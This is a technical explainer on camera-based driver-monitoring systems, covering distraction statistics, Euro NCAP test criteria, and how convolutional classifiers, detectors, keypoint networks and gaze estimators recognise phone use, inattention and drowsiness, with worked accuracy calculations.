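# Camera-based driver monitoring with convolutional networks: accuracy, robustness and safety

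## What a driver-monitoring camera does

A driver-monitoring system assesses the driver's state, for instance whether they are looking at the road or falling asleep, and then warns the driver or changes how the car responds. Many current systems use a small camera pointed at the driver's face and a lamp that emits near-infrared light. This light is just beyond the visible range, so the camera can work at night without the lamp dazzling anyone. Software, now often a convolutional neural network, uses the images to estimate where the driver is looking, how far their eyelids are open or whether they are holding a phone. Since 7 July 2026, every new car and van in the EU must have a distraction warning system (European Commission, *Safer cars, safer roads*, 2026). In practice that means a camera, and Service-Public, the French government's information site, describes the required equipment as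 a camera behind the steering wheel.

### Deaths linked to distraction

Police in the United States linked 3,208 road deaths to distracted drivers in 2024, about 8% of the total, according to *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026), a research note from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. An estimated 315,167 people were injured in such crashes. Only 437 of the deaths came in crashes where police reported that a driver was using a phone.

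The true figures are probably higher, because police arrive after the crash and often there is no witness. Drivers who were texting have good reason not to admit it, and those who died cannot be asked. Report forms also differ. Some have a box for distraction, while others include it only if the officer mentions it in the narrative. NHTSA warns that these differences may inflate the count in some states and lower it in others, but another estimate it cites suggests a large net undercount. Based on a study of everyday driving, that estimate is that distraction was involved in 29% of all crashes in 2019 and that those crashes killed 10,546 people. In police reports for 2024, distraction was involved in 12% of crashes.

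British records have the same weakness. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for the government's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, lists distraction as a contributory factor in 6.4% of fatal collisions and fatigue in 3.3%. For Europe as a whole, it cites a range of 10 to 30% of collisions for distraction. Such a wide range is a poor basis for predicting how many lives a camera could save. The categories add to the problem, because the American distraction category includes daydreaming and talking to passengers, which drivers often do with their eyes on the road.

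### Early systems

Toyota (2005) announced the first production system in September of that year. A camera on the steering column sent images to a computer, which determined the direction of the driver's face. If a collision looked likely and the driver was not facing forward, the system gave its collision warning sooner. The camera reached the Japanese market in March 2006.

That August Lexus (2006), Toyota's luxury brand, described a version for its LS 460 with six near-infrared LEDs. At start-up the system plotted the driver's eyes, nose and mouth and measured the width and centre line of the face as a reference for detecting a turned head. If the driver's head was turned away and an obstacle was ahead, the car lit a warning light and sounded a buzzer. If nothing changed, it briefly applied the brakes, then prepared for emergency braking and tightened the front seatbelts. Toyota (2008)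 added a check on whether the driver's eyelids were open. These systems already had most of the features of a modern one, but they reacted only when a collision threatened, so a driver could look at the passenger for ten seconds on an empty road without getting a warning.

Until the 2010s, engineers mostly chose by hand which measurements to take from an image, such as eyelid position, and passed them to a fairly simple statistical method. Convolutional networks then began to replace this approach. *Artificial Intelligence Methods in In-Cabin Use Cases* (Rong, Han and colleagues, 2021) surveys both. In one experiment it describes, researchers sorted images into seven activities: four kinds of normal driving, including mirror checks, and three distractions, such as texting. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, did better with images of the driver's body than an earlier method had done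 with measured head and body positions. By 2018, carmakers were also selling cameras that warned of inattention even when nothing was in the car's path.

### From lamp to warning

Palao, Fredriksson and Lenné, in *Euro NCAP's Current and Future In-Cabin Monitoring Systems Assessment*, divide the work into sensing, driver state and vehicle response. Euro NCAP is the European programme that awards new cars their safety stars. (Lenné works for Seeing Machines, which sells driver-monitoring systems.)

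Suppose a driver on a dark road at 80 km/h looks down at the central touchscreen. The LEDs light the driver's face and the camera records a grey image. The software finds the face, then locates keypoints on it, such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lids. It uses these to estimate the angle of the head and the direction of the eyes, then matches the line of sight to a region of the cabin. The result for this image is "eyes on touchscreen", which is no cause for alarm because drivers often glance at their screens and dials.

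A driver-monitoring system tells a glance from a distraction by timing how long the driver looks away. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) counts one continuous look away of 3 to 4 seconds as a long distraction, and brief looks that add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period as a short distraction. For a camera running at 30 frames a second, three seconds of looking away means 90 consecutive images classified the same way. At 80 km/h, the car travels 67 metres in that time.

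The car can then warn the driver by showing a symbol and either sounding a chime or vibrating the seat. Or it can make its other safety systems more sensitive without warning the driver, so that a collision warning or automatic braking comes earlier than it would for an attentive driver. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) defines separate activation times for the two responses. Added sensitivity suits a long look at a mirror, which is part of driving, and in that case Euro NCAP awards points for it but none for a warning.

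An error early in this chain affects every later step. If sunglasses block the lamp's wavelength, the camera gets no image of the eyes, and no timer can correct for this. Euro NCAP accepts that very dark lenses, a hat or a hand at the top of the steering wheel may stop a system from working, provided the car alerts the driver to the problem within ten seconds.

### The states a system may estimate

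"Driver state" covers several quite different judgements, and a system that makes one of them well may not attempt the others.

| Judgement | Evidence in the image | Euro NCAP's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Posture and phone use | Hands, arms, torso, a visible phone | Repeated glances towards a phone |
| Gaze | Head angle and eye direction | One look away of 3 to 4 seconds, or 10 seconds in total within 30 |
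| Sleepiness | Eyelids and blinking | A rating above 7 on a nine-point sleepiness scale; eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds (microsleep) or at least 3 (sleep) |
| Impairment by alcohol or drugs | Changes in eye movement | Points available, with no set measure |
| Unresponsiveness | Closed eyes, or no reaction to a warning | Eyes closed for at least 6 seconds, or gaze still off the road 3 seconds after a warning |
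| Identity | The face as a whole | None |

Euro NCAP defines phone use as a pattern of glances, so a system can pass by tracking the driver's eyes without detecting the phone. Much of the research on posture instead labels an image "texting" based on the phone and the hand holding it. A driver who holds a phone while watching the road therefore counts as using it under the research labels but not under Euro NCAP's definition.

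Sleepiness is harder to establish than either, because a single image can't show it. Closed eyes are easy to see, but by then the driver may be asleep, and the earlier signs vary from person to person. Developers therefore need recordings of drowsy people and an independent measure of how drowsy they were, usually the driver's own rating. There is even less evidence on alcohol. Palao and colleagues cite a few simulator studies in which drinking altered eye movements. They also concede that a camera that tracks gaze fails to detect cognitive distraction, where the driver's eyes stay on the road but their mind wanders.

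Identity stands apart from the rest, since it concerns who is driving, and EU law forbids the mandatory distraction warning to depend on it.

### Direct monitoring and inference from steering

Direct monitoring judges the driver from images of the face or body, while indirect monitoring infers the driver's state from what the car does. Deans and colleagues describe two early indirect systems. Volvo's 2007 system used a forward-facing camera to follow the car's position between the lane markings, and the one Mercedes-Benz introduced in 2009 analysed steering movements along with more than 70 other parameters. Both systems rely on the way sleepiness changes driving. Sleepy drivers make fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, and the car's position in its lane varies more. Indirect monitoring is cheap because cars already have a steering-angle sensor for stability control,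 and it doesn't require filming the driver.

Steering-based monitoring misses a good deal. Volvo's system started only at 65 km/h and needed clear lane markings, which rules out most town driving. Side wind and rough surfaces also disturb the steering. If a driver looks at a phone for four seconds on a straight road, the steering may not change until the car has drifted. The method doesn't work under partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must keep watching the road, because the driver no longer makes the steering movements. Some carmakers instead used sensors to detect hands on the wheel, and some drivers hung weights on it to fool the sensors.

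A camera works at any speed and detects glances directly. It fails when it cannot image the face properly, for example because of glasses, narrow eye openings or an unusual seating position, and when the driver's mind wanders. Deans and colleagues quote a 2022 review of drowsiness detectors in which image-based methods scored between 72% and 99.6% accuracy and vehicle-based ones as low as 62%. These figures favour cameras but deserve little weight, because they came mostly from laboratories with differing protocols, and in many of the datasets the subjects were acting, even faking yawns. The reviewers expect a combination of camera and vehicle signals to be the most robust, which seems right for drowsiness. For distraction, steering data seems unlikely to add anything in time to be useful.

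### Convolutional networks

A computer stores the driver's image as a grid of brightness values, here from 0 for black to 255 for white. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole grid. Each filter is also a grid of numbers, called weights.

A strip of image three pixels high might have the brightness values 20, 20, 20, 90, 90, 90 in every row, with a dark headrest on the left and a lit cheek on the right. A filter of three rows by three columns, with the weights −1, 0, 1 in every row, multiplies each brightness it covers by the corresponding weight and adds up the results. Over the first three columns of the strip, each row gives −20 + 0 + 20 = 0, so the total is 0. One column to the right, each row gives −20 + 0 + 90 = 70, so the total is 210. The next position also gives 210 and the last gives 0. The output, 0, 210, 210, 0, is large at the edge of the face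 and zero where the brightness is even.

The same nine weights find that edge wherever it falls in the image, which matters when drivers move their seats. A unit connected separately to every pixel of a 224 by 224 image would need 50,176 weights. A real network has many filters in its first layer, and further layers apply filters to the outputs of the layer before. These layers combine edges into shapes such as the curve of an eyelid or the corner of a phone, and the last layer converts the results into a score for each possible answer.

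The network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them using images that people have already labelled. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the network gives "texting" a probability of 0.2 for an image labelled "texting", the error is 1.61. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the error, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. If the probability later rises to 0.6, the error for that image falls to 0.51. Repeating these adjustments over many thousands of images produces useful filters, but it will just as readily produce filters that respond to a driver's shirt if the shirt happens to correlate with the label.

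A classifier is a network trained to give a whole image one label, such as "texting" or "safe driving". A detector finds objects and draws a labelled box around each, such as a phone at the lower left and a hand overlapping it. Training images for a classifier take less work to prepare, because a person can label each with one click, whereas a detector needs someone to draw the boxes. But a detector's output is easier to check, and other software can use the positions, for instance to tell a phone in the hand from one lying on the seat.

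Both kinds lose accuracy under domain shift, a difference between training conditions and conditions of use. In the strip of face and headrest, for example, if weaker light halves the contrast, the same edge produces 105 instead of 210, and later layers that came to depend on values near 210 may no longer respond. Moving the camera from the steering column to the mirror changes much more in the image than contrast.

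### Measuring accuracy

The National Safety Council's *Distracted Driving*, drawing on a national survey by observers, reports that 4.5% of American drivers were visibly manipulating a hand-held device at an average daylight moment in 2024. A hypothetical test with the same share could consist of 10,000 ten-second stretches of driving, with the driver handling a phone in 450 of them. The system can give at most one warning per stretch.

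| | Driver handling a phone | Driver not handling a phone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System warns | 270 | 95 | 365 |
| System does not warn | 180 | 9,455 | 9,635 |
| Total | 450 | 9,550 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 270 plus 9,455 out of 10,000, or 97%. The true positive rate is the share of real events the system detects, 270 out of 450, or 60%. Precision is the share of warnings that are justified, 270 out of 365, or 74%. The false alarm rate is how often the system warns when nothing is wrong, 95 times in just under 28 hours, or about 3.4 times an hour.

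A driver-monitoring system can be 97% accurate and still miss four in ten phone users. Its accuracy is high because drivers are attentive most of the time, and each attentive stretch without a warning counts as correct. A system that never issued a warning would score 95.5% on the same test.

Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common the behaviour is. If the same system monitors careful drivers who handle a phone in only 50 of 10,000 stretches, it still detects 60% of events, or 30, and still warns wrongly in about 1% of the other stretches, or 99. Precision drops from 74% to 23%, so roughly three warnings in four are wrong, while accuracy rises to almost 99%. Many research datasets contain far more distraction than any real road, which inflates precision.

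A buyer would want to know a system's true positive rate and its false alarms per hour, both measured in realistic driving. Euro NCAP now has manufacturers report the true positive rate to it. In 2025, Deans and colleagues found no published accuracy results from a standard test for any system on the market.

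## Recognising posture, hands and phones

A network that recognises when a driver is holding a phone can output one label for the whole image, boxes around the hands and the phone, or the positions of the driver's joints. Some systems analyse a few seconds of video instead of single images, and others compare an image with written descriptions. For a car on sale today, a small classifier or a fast detector is the safest choice, because both run on cheap hardware and developers know their typical errors.

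| Method | Output | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image classifier | One label, such as "texting" | Quick to label, cheap to run | No location to check; one activity at a time |
| Detector | Boxes around hands, face, phone or wheel | Other software can check and reuse the positions | Slow to label; misses hidden phones and overlapping hands |
| Keypoint network | Positions of wrists, elbows and shoulders | Measures posture directly | Does not locate the phone; needs a further step to name the activity |
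| Short video clip | A label with a start and end time | Movement separates gestures that look alike in a still | More computing, more delay, harder labelling |
| Vision-language model | The best match among written descriptions | Needs no labelled images of drivers | Less accurate so far; large versions are too slow |

### Whole-image classifiers

The last layer of a classifier produces one score for each label, and a score can be any number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. If the scores are 2 for "talking on the phone", 1 for "texting" and 0 for "safe driving", the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probabilities are therefore 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

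Cross-entropy loss, the logarithmic error measure from the previous section, is 0.41 here if the driver was talking and 1.41 if the driver was texting. The slope of this loss with respect to each score is the probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. If the driver was texting, the slopes are 0.67 for "talking", 0.09 for "safe driving" and −0.76 for "texting", so training lowers the "talking" score much more than the "safe driving" score and raises the "texting" score.

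The network's probabilities always add up to 1 across the listed activities. A driver who is drinking while on the phone can therefore get only one label, and a driver unfolding a map gets a label from the list even if none fits. Keeping the probabilities is still more useful than keeping only the top label. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* explains that later software can then weigh the network's confidence against how serious a mistake would be.

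Abouelnaga, Eraqi and Moustafa (2017), in *Real-time Distracted Driver Posture Classification*, filmed 31 people in ten postures with a smartphone strapped to the handle above the passenger seat. They trained two networks, AlexNet and the newer Inception V3, on four versions of each image: the whole picture, the face, the hands, and the face and hands together. Inception V3 reached 95.17% accuracy with whole images, 91.62% with hands and 88.82% with faces. A weighted average of all eight networks' outputs reached 95.98%, and a plain average reached 95.77%. They chose the weights with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best sets of weights, mixes them and makes random changes. Adding seven networks plus face and hand detection to the whole-image Inception V3 thus raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. A pair of AlexNets that could run in real time on an ordinary processor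 reached 94.29%.

Baheti, Gajre and Talbar, in *Detection of Distracted Driver using Convolutional Neural Network*, did better the following year with a single network. They started with VGG-16, already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained it further on the same driver images. It labelled every training image correctly but only 94.44% of the test images, a sign that it had partly memorised the training set. Switching off random units during training, penalising large weights and rescaling the outputs of each layer raised test accuracy to 96.31%. Replacing the last, fully connected layers with small convolutions cut the network from 140 million weights to 15 million and lowered accuracy only to 95.54%. Neither paper reports excluding the test drivers from the training images, so both probably overstate accuracy on new drivers.

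The errors of the 96.31% network follow a pattern:

| True posture | Images | Most common wrong label | Errors of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe driving | 922 | Talking to passenger | 15 |
| Phone call, left hand | 341 | Texting, left hand | 14 |
| Phone call, right hand | 306 | Texting, right hand | 10 |
| Hair and makeup | 301 | Safe driving | 10 |
| Reaching behind | 290 | Safe driving | 9 |

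Mistaking a call for texting hardly matters in a warning system, since both are phone use. Labelling a distracted driver safe matters more, and the network did this in 47 of 3,409 images of distracted drivers, or 1.4%. It also mislabelled 40 of the 922 images of safe driving. At 30 images a second, that rate would produce more than one wrong label every second, so a usable system has to combine many images before it warns.

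### Hands near the face

A driver touching their hair can look very much like one making a call, but Baheti and colleagues' network classified none of its 301 hair and makeup images as phone use. This is probably because "hair and makeup" was one of its ten labels. If a network's training images show hands beside the ear only during calls, the hand alone becomes strong evidence of a call.

Ahsani and Khalaj (2025) tested this idea in *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* with a 17-label classifier. Its labels include four kinds of phone use and similar-looking gestures, such as a hand on the hair, which is easily mistaken for a call, or a hand on the control panel, which is easily mistaken for texting. They trained and tested the classifier on about 800,000 images, using different drivers and vehicles in the test set.

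The look-alike labels cut false alerts from 1.8 to 1.2 a minute and raised the macro-F1 score from 0.71 to 0.78. F1 combines precision and true positive rate, and macro-F1 is its average over all labels, counting rare and common ones equally. The drop in false alerts is better evidence, because changing the list of labels also changes what macro-F1 averages over. When the researchers also required a behaviour to last about a second, false alerts fell to 0.3 a minute, or 18 an hour, which is still far more than most drivers would tolerate.

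Extra labels work only for gestures the developer has anticipated and collected examples of. The training data also needs examples of drivers holding a sandwich to their mouth or resting their head on a hand.

### Boxes around hands, faces and phones

A detector can identify phone use by locating the phone itself. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) sets out a two-stage design that other researchers soon adapted to drivers. Convolutional layers first reduce the image to a grid of about 2,400 positions. At each position the detector places nine candidate boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, or about 21,600 in total. For each box, a small network then outputs the probability that it contains an object of any kind, along with four numbers for adjusting the box.

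Training requires a way to judge whether a candidate box fits an object. Intersection over union is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a candidate measures 64 by 64 pixels, the true box around a phone is 56 wide and 72 high, and they share a region of 56 by 64, their intersection over union is 3,584 / 4,544, or about 0.79.

- Shared area: 56 × 64 = 3,584
- Total area: 4,096 + 4,032 − 3,584 = 4,544
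- Intersection over union: 3,584 / 4,544 = 0.79

Ren and colleagues count a candidate as an object if this figure exceeds 0.7 and as background if it is below 0.3 for every true box. Training ignores most candidates in between. If no candidate reaches 0.7 for some object, the one with the highest figure still counts as an object.

The four adjustments, which engineers call box regression, move and stretch a candidate to fit the object. Suppose the candidate's centre is at (200, 300), counting pixels from the top left, and the phone's is at (204, 296). The correct adjustments are then:

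- horizontal shift: (204 − 200) / 64 = 0.06
- vertical shift: (296 − 300) / 64 = −0.06
- width: ln(56 / 64) = −0.13
- height: ln(72 / 64) = 0.12

Dividing by the candidate's size makes a four-pixel error count for more on a small box than on a large one. Taking the logarithm makes a box twice as wide as it should be count as equally wrong as one half as wide. The total loss adds the cross-entropy for "object or background" to the error in these four numbers, and that error counts only for candidates that match an object. Because background candidates far outnumber the rest, the researchers train on a random sample of 256 candidates per image, of which up to half are matches.

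A second stage scores the most promising boxes, about 300 per image, for every class, such as "hand" or "face", and adjusts their edges again. Several boxes usually remain around the same object. Non-maximum suppression, which *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also lists among the steps for choosing candidates, removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the next highest-scoring box that remains. With a limit of 0.5, a phone box scoring 0.92 would eliminate one that scored 0.85 and overlapped it by 0.79. A box around another phone in the cup holder would remain. But if the driver's hands cross at the top of the wheel, this step can delete the correct box around one of them.

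Le, Zheng and colleagues (2016) adapted Faster R-CNN in *Multiple Scale Faster-RCNN Approach to Driver's Cell-phone Usage* because hands are small. A hand 64 pixels across covers only four by four grid cells in the last convolutional layer, so they also fed the second stage features from two earlier layers with finer grids. Even people often could not make out the phone in the low-resolution videos of drivers' faces, so the system detected the face and hands instead. It counted a hand box immediately to the left or right of the face as phone use.

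This rule classified 94.2% of 13,023 test images correctly, compared with 92.4% for the unmodified detector. Always answering "no phone" would have scored 71%. The rule would wrongly flag a driver scratching an ear and miss one texting in their lap.

Le and colleagues counted a hand as on the wheel if at least 5% of the hand box overlapped the wheel box. Their system determined whether any hand was on the wheel with 93% accuracy. However, at least one hand was on the wheel in 5,216 of the 5,500 test images, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 95%. The system gave the correct number of hands only 65% of the time, partly because one hand often hid the other.

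It was also far too slow, taking about 17 seconds per image for phone use on a desktop processor. Detectors of the YOLO family ("You Only Look Once") are faster because they predict boxes and classes in a single pass. In the basic scheme, described in *Vision-Based Driver Drowsiness Monitoring* (2025), the network divides the image into a grid, and each cell proposes a few boxes. A box's confidence estimates the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by the expected intersection over union. If these are 0.95 and 0.8, the confidence is 0.76. Multiplying that by a 0.9 probability that the object is a phone gives a final score of 0.68. Newer versions differ in their details but still use a single pass.

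Ma, Taghavifar and colleagues (2026), in *A Driver Behavior Detection Method Based on Improved YOLOv11*, report a mean average precision of 99.13%. This measure averages precision over the range of achievable true positive rates, then over all classes. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. Averaged over increasingly strict thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the score falls to 82.54%. *YOLOv12-Based Driver Monitoring System* shows a similar drop, from 96% to 75%. So these detectors find nearly everything in their test images but often draw the box loosely. Loose boxes matter little for detecting whether a phone is present, but they matter more for a rule like the 5% overlap, where a few pixels can change the answer.

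The four classes in the YOLOv12 system are safe driving, distracted, drowsy and smartphone usage. A box labelled "distracted" can hardly mark anything more specific than the driver, so this detector works much like a classifier and loses the main advantage of boxes. *FPI-Det* (2025) makes better use of boxes by labelling both faces and phones in its 22,879 images and applying a fixed rule to the detected boxes to infer phone use. An engineer can inspect this rule when it fails, but it works only if the phone is visible.

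### Keypoints and seat belts

A keypoint network locates the driver's joints, and other software can use their positions to work out posture. *NADS-Net* (Chun, Ghalehjegh and colleagues, 2019) presents one for drivers and front passengers that also marks the seat belt. It first uses ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, to convert an image of 384 by 384 pixels into four grids with 96, 48, 24 and 12 cells per side. The coarse grids summarise large areas such as the torso, while the fine ones preserve exact positions. Further layers enlarge the smaller grids to 96 by 96 and stack all four together. Three small branches then take this stack as input.

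The keypoint branch produces ten maps, one for each of nine body points and one for the background. Each cell holds the probability that the point lies there, so a peak in the "right wrist" map marks the wrist. If two people are in the picture, the software must also match each wrist to the right person. The second branch therefore produces a field of arrows that point along each limb. The software checks how well the arrows line up between each possible elbow and wrist, then pairs the joints that fit best.

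The seat-belt branch predicts the probability that each cell is part of a belt, and a threshold turns these probabilities into a mask. Chun and colleagues hoped that comparing the mask with the body points would eventually reveal an incorrectly worn belt, such as one under the arm.

In one study, researchers filmed 100 people in one car model and tested a network on 7,721 images. It placed 89% of body points correctly, though accuracy varied somewhat between groups of drivers. Training on general photographs alone gave 84%, and training on the car images alone gave 77%. A point counted as correct if it was within half the headrest's diagonal, or roughly half a head, of its true position. This seems too loose to tell a hand at the ear from one at the chin.

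The belt results look poor, with an intersection over union of only 46.57%. Chun and colleagues attribute most of the error to masks that were thinner than the hand-drawn belts, and small errors in width do lower the score sharply for thin shapes. If a belt is ten pixels wide and the mask covers only the middle five, the score is 50% even though the mask is in the right place. But thin masks can't be the whole explanation. A mask that was merely too thin would lie entirely inside the true belt, so its precision would be close to 100%. The reported precision was 63.58%, so more than a third of the marked pixels were outside the hand-drawn belt. Inconsistent labelling may account for some of them, since some annotators included the buckle and others did not.

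When the researchers traced which pixels influenced the right-wrist estimate, the face contributed heavily. The network may therefore be inferring part of the wrist's position from the head, so the estimate may be unreliable when the hand is doing something unusual. Even a wrist correctly located beside the ear doesn't show whether the hand is holding a phone, so keypoints work best alongside a detector when the task is to recognise phone use.

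### Short video clips

A still image of someone reaching back can look like someone lifting a drink. Abouelnaga and colleagues found this confusion in their results and attributed it to the lack of context from before and after the image. A network that takes several seconds of video can use the direction of movement.

*A Two-stage Transformer Framework for Temporal Localization of Distracted Driver Behaviors* (2026) uses a small YOLO detector to find the people in each frame, then crops the frame to the largest one, assumed to be the driver. A transformer, a kind of network that relates every part of its input to every other part, then identifies the action and when it starts and stops. The 11 listed distractions include picking something up from the floor on the driver's side or the passenger's side, which is hard to identify from a single frame.

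Clips need more labelling and computing than single images, because people must mark the start and end of each action in the training videos and the car's computer must hold and process many frames at once. The result also comes later, because the system must first record part of the movement. The cropping rule may also select a passenger instead of the driver, since a passenger sitting closer to the camera may have the larger box. For a phone held in view for several seconds, combining the labels of single images takes less work and is probably good enough. Clips make more sense for brief actions such as reaching.

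### Fitting the network into a car

The computer in a car has tight limits on cost, power and heat. Ahsani and Khalaj ran their 17-label classifier on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, without a graphics processor. They tried image sizes from 192 to 640 pixels per side and chose 320, which preserved enough detail of the hands and face at an acceptable speed.

The classifier uses 8-bit quantisation to run fast enough. Networks usually store each weight as a 32-bit number. Quantisation replaces it with a whole number from −128 to 127, which is multiplied by a scale that many weights share. With a scale of 0.005, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 25, which stands for 0.125. The error is small, and the classifier's 15.8 million weights shrink from about 63 megabytes to 16. Processors can also do several 8-bit multiplications in the time one 32-bit multiplication takes.

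The outputs of each layer also need a scale, and the range of those outputs depends on the image. Developers therefore run a set of calibration images through the network and record the range of values. For the second board that Ahsani and Khalaj tested, this set typically has 200 to 500 images. If it contains no dark cabins, a night image may produce values outside the recorded range, and the conversion cuts them off at the limit.

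The Raspberry Pi processed about 16 images a second. Each took 57 milliseconds, 38 of them in the network and the rest in tasks such as reading the camera. A Google Coral board, which has a chip designed for 8-bit networks, processed about 25 images a second. Either rate is enough to detect someone holding a phone for several seconds. But Ahsani and Khalaj don't report how much the rounding reduced accuracy. They also used a colour camera, so their results may not apply to the near-infrared cameras in many production cars.

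Simpler tasks can run on even cheaper hardware. *Low Cost Driver Monitoring System Using Deep Learning* describes a classifier that runs on a $15 Raspberry Pi and distinguishes safe driving, distraction, drowsiness and phone use at ten images a second, with accuracy above 90%. Detectors are also getting smaller. *Driver Behavior Detection Method Based on Improved YOLOv8* (2026) reports a model with about a third fewer weights and calculations than YOLOv5s, an older small detector, and higher accuracy.

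### Vision-language models

All of these networks need labelled images of drivers. A vision-language model doesn't, because it has already learned from large numbers of captioned pictures. CLIP, a widely used model from 2021, turns an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers of equal length. It is trained to bring the two lists closer together when the picture and caption match. To classify a driver, the software compares the image with sentences such as "drinking water while driving" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained on the task itself.

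Miyata, Miyata and Morris (2026), in *Zero-Shot Distracted Driver Detection via Vision Language Models with Double Decoupling*, found that CLIP grouped images more by driver than by activity. For one driver, the standard method labelled 93.3% of the images in three distracted categories as safe driving. To remove what stays the same about each driver, they subtracted the average of that driver's image embeddings, the lists of numbers CLIP uses to represent images. They also adjusted the text embeddings to make them more distinct from one another, and reworded the descriptions, for instance replacing "driving safely" with "holding steering wheel with both hands while driving".

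Together, the three changes raised accuracy from 45.5% to 54.6% on State Farm, a public set of driver images with ten postures, and from 66.5% to 75.9% on SAM-DD, a similar set from Singapore. Subtracting the average alone had lowered accuracy on SAM-DD to 52.5%. On that set, the improved method detected 99.8% of drinking but only 40.3% of texting with the left hand and 30.7% of drivers with their heads dropped. When it only had to detect whether the driver was distracted, it still missed 10.9% of distracted images, down from 32.6%.

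These accuracies are far below the 95 to 96% of the early trained classifiers, but those classifiers had probably trained on images of the drivers they were tested on, which would have raised their scores. The subtraction may also work less well in a real car. Drivers in these datasets perform distractions as well as driving normally, so the average covers a mixture of postures. Someone who has just set off is mostly driving normally, so subtracting their average could remove the features that identify safe driving. Miyata and colleagues suggest calibrating the system at the start of a drive but have not established how many images that would take.

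This kind of model may be fast enough for driver monitoring. The CLIP method took about 10 milliseconds per image on a powerful desktop graphics card, and a related model designed for phones takes 58 milliseconds on an iPhone 12 Pro Max. Larger models that generate text are much slower. Llama 3.2, a 2024 model with 11 billion weights, took about three seconds per image on the same card. Newer models would probably be more accurate than CLIP or Llama 3.2, but one that takes seconds per image is better suited to labelling training data than to monitoring a driver.

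## Measuring gaze, head direction and eyelid closure

Production systems rely mainly on head direction, gaze and eyelid closure, because a driver can look away from the road with both hands on the wheel. Recent gaze networks are off by 5 to 7 degrees on average when tested on people who were not in the training images. That is accurate enough to distinguish the road from the instrument cluster in most images, but often not from a phone held high. Cameras detect closed eyes well but often miss the earlier stages of sleepiness.

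### From a face to a direction

After finding the face and its keypoints, the software rotates a standard three-dimensional face model until its points line up with those in the image. The rotation gives the head pose as three angles: yaw for turning left or right, pitch for nodding up or down, and roll for tilting towards a shoulder.

A simplified calculation shows how to estimate yaw from a flat image. Suppose the outer eye corners are 9 cm apart and the tip of the nose is 3 cm in front of the line between them. If the head turns by an angle θ, the nose appears to move sideways by 3 sin θ, while the gap between the eye corners appears to shrink to 9 cos θ. Dividing the first by the second cancels out the driver's distance from the camera and gives tan θ / 3. A measured ratio of 0.12 therefore means that tan θ is 0.36 and the head has turned about 20°.

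The eyes may point in a different direction from the head. Older eye trackers found the pupil and the lamp's reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and calculated the gaze from their positions. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* that these trackers needed special hardware and a laborious calibration for each person. Most recent research instead uses a network trained to estimate the yaw and pitch of the gaze directly from an image of the face. An eye that looks the same in two images can be pointing in different directions if the head has turned, so Cao and colleagues' network also uses the head pose to scale and shift the features it extracts from the face.

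Training a gaze-estimation network requires images in which the true gaze direction is known. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *What Do You See in Vehicle?*, photographed 125 people with an infrared camera behind the steering wheel. Each person looked at numbered stickers around the cabin, for three seconds at a time, and said the number aloud. The true gaze direction is the line from the face to the sticker. The infrared camera faced the driver and could not see the stickers, so the researchers measured their positions with a depth camera pointing the other way. They placed a transparent chessboard between the two cameras to find the cameras' relative position.

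### What an error of seven degrees means

When Cheng and colleagues tested their best network on people it had not been trained on, its estimated direction was off by an average of 6.71°.

| Error below | 2° | 4° | 6° | 8° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images | 22.1% | 36.0% | 50.3% | 68.4% |

Progress since then has been slow. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *LISA* an error of 7.05° on the same images, but they compared their network only with the weaker of Cheng and colleagues' two networks. They also trained on 22 drivers from Look Both Ways, a dataset of people driving on real roads, and got an error of 5.39° on the other six. However, all the drivers wore eye-tracking glasses to record their true gaze, so the network learned from faces that look different from those in an ordinary car. *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human-Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin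 Tracking Dropouts* (2026) cautions against comparing errors across driving datasets because their definitions and measurements of gaze differ.

At 75 cm, roughly the distance to the instrument cluster, an error of 6.71° shifts the estimated point by almost 9 cm. Whether this matters depends on the angle between the targets as seen by the driver. The positions below are plausible for a car, with the driver's eyes 1.2 m above the road.

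| Target | Position relative to the eyes | Angle below horizontal | Gap from the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 30 m ahead, 1.2 m below | 2.3° | |
| Phone held above the wheel | 55 cm ahead, 10 cm below | 10.3° | 8.0° |
| Instrument cluster | 75 cm ahead, 25 cm below | 18.4° | 16.1° |
| Phone in the lap | 30 cm ahead, 55 cm below | 61.4° | 59.1° |

If the software sets the boundary halfway between the road and the cluster, an estimate must be off by about 8° toward the other target to cross it. In Cheng and colleagues' results, 31.6% of errors were that large. If errors point up as often as down, at most half of these cross the boundary, so the software classifies a single image correctly at least 84% of the time. For the phone above the wheel, the margin is only 4°, and the same calculation gives a minimum of 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. The real figures are probably higher, because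 many errors are sideways. A phone in the lap is much easier to distinguish from the road.

Averaging many images reduces random errors but not constant ones, such as a particular driver's gaze always being measured 5° too low. Calibration can correct a constant error if the driver's true gaze direction is known at some moment. This direction could be estimated by assuming that a driver on a straight road mostly looks ahead.

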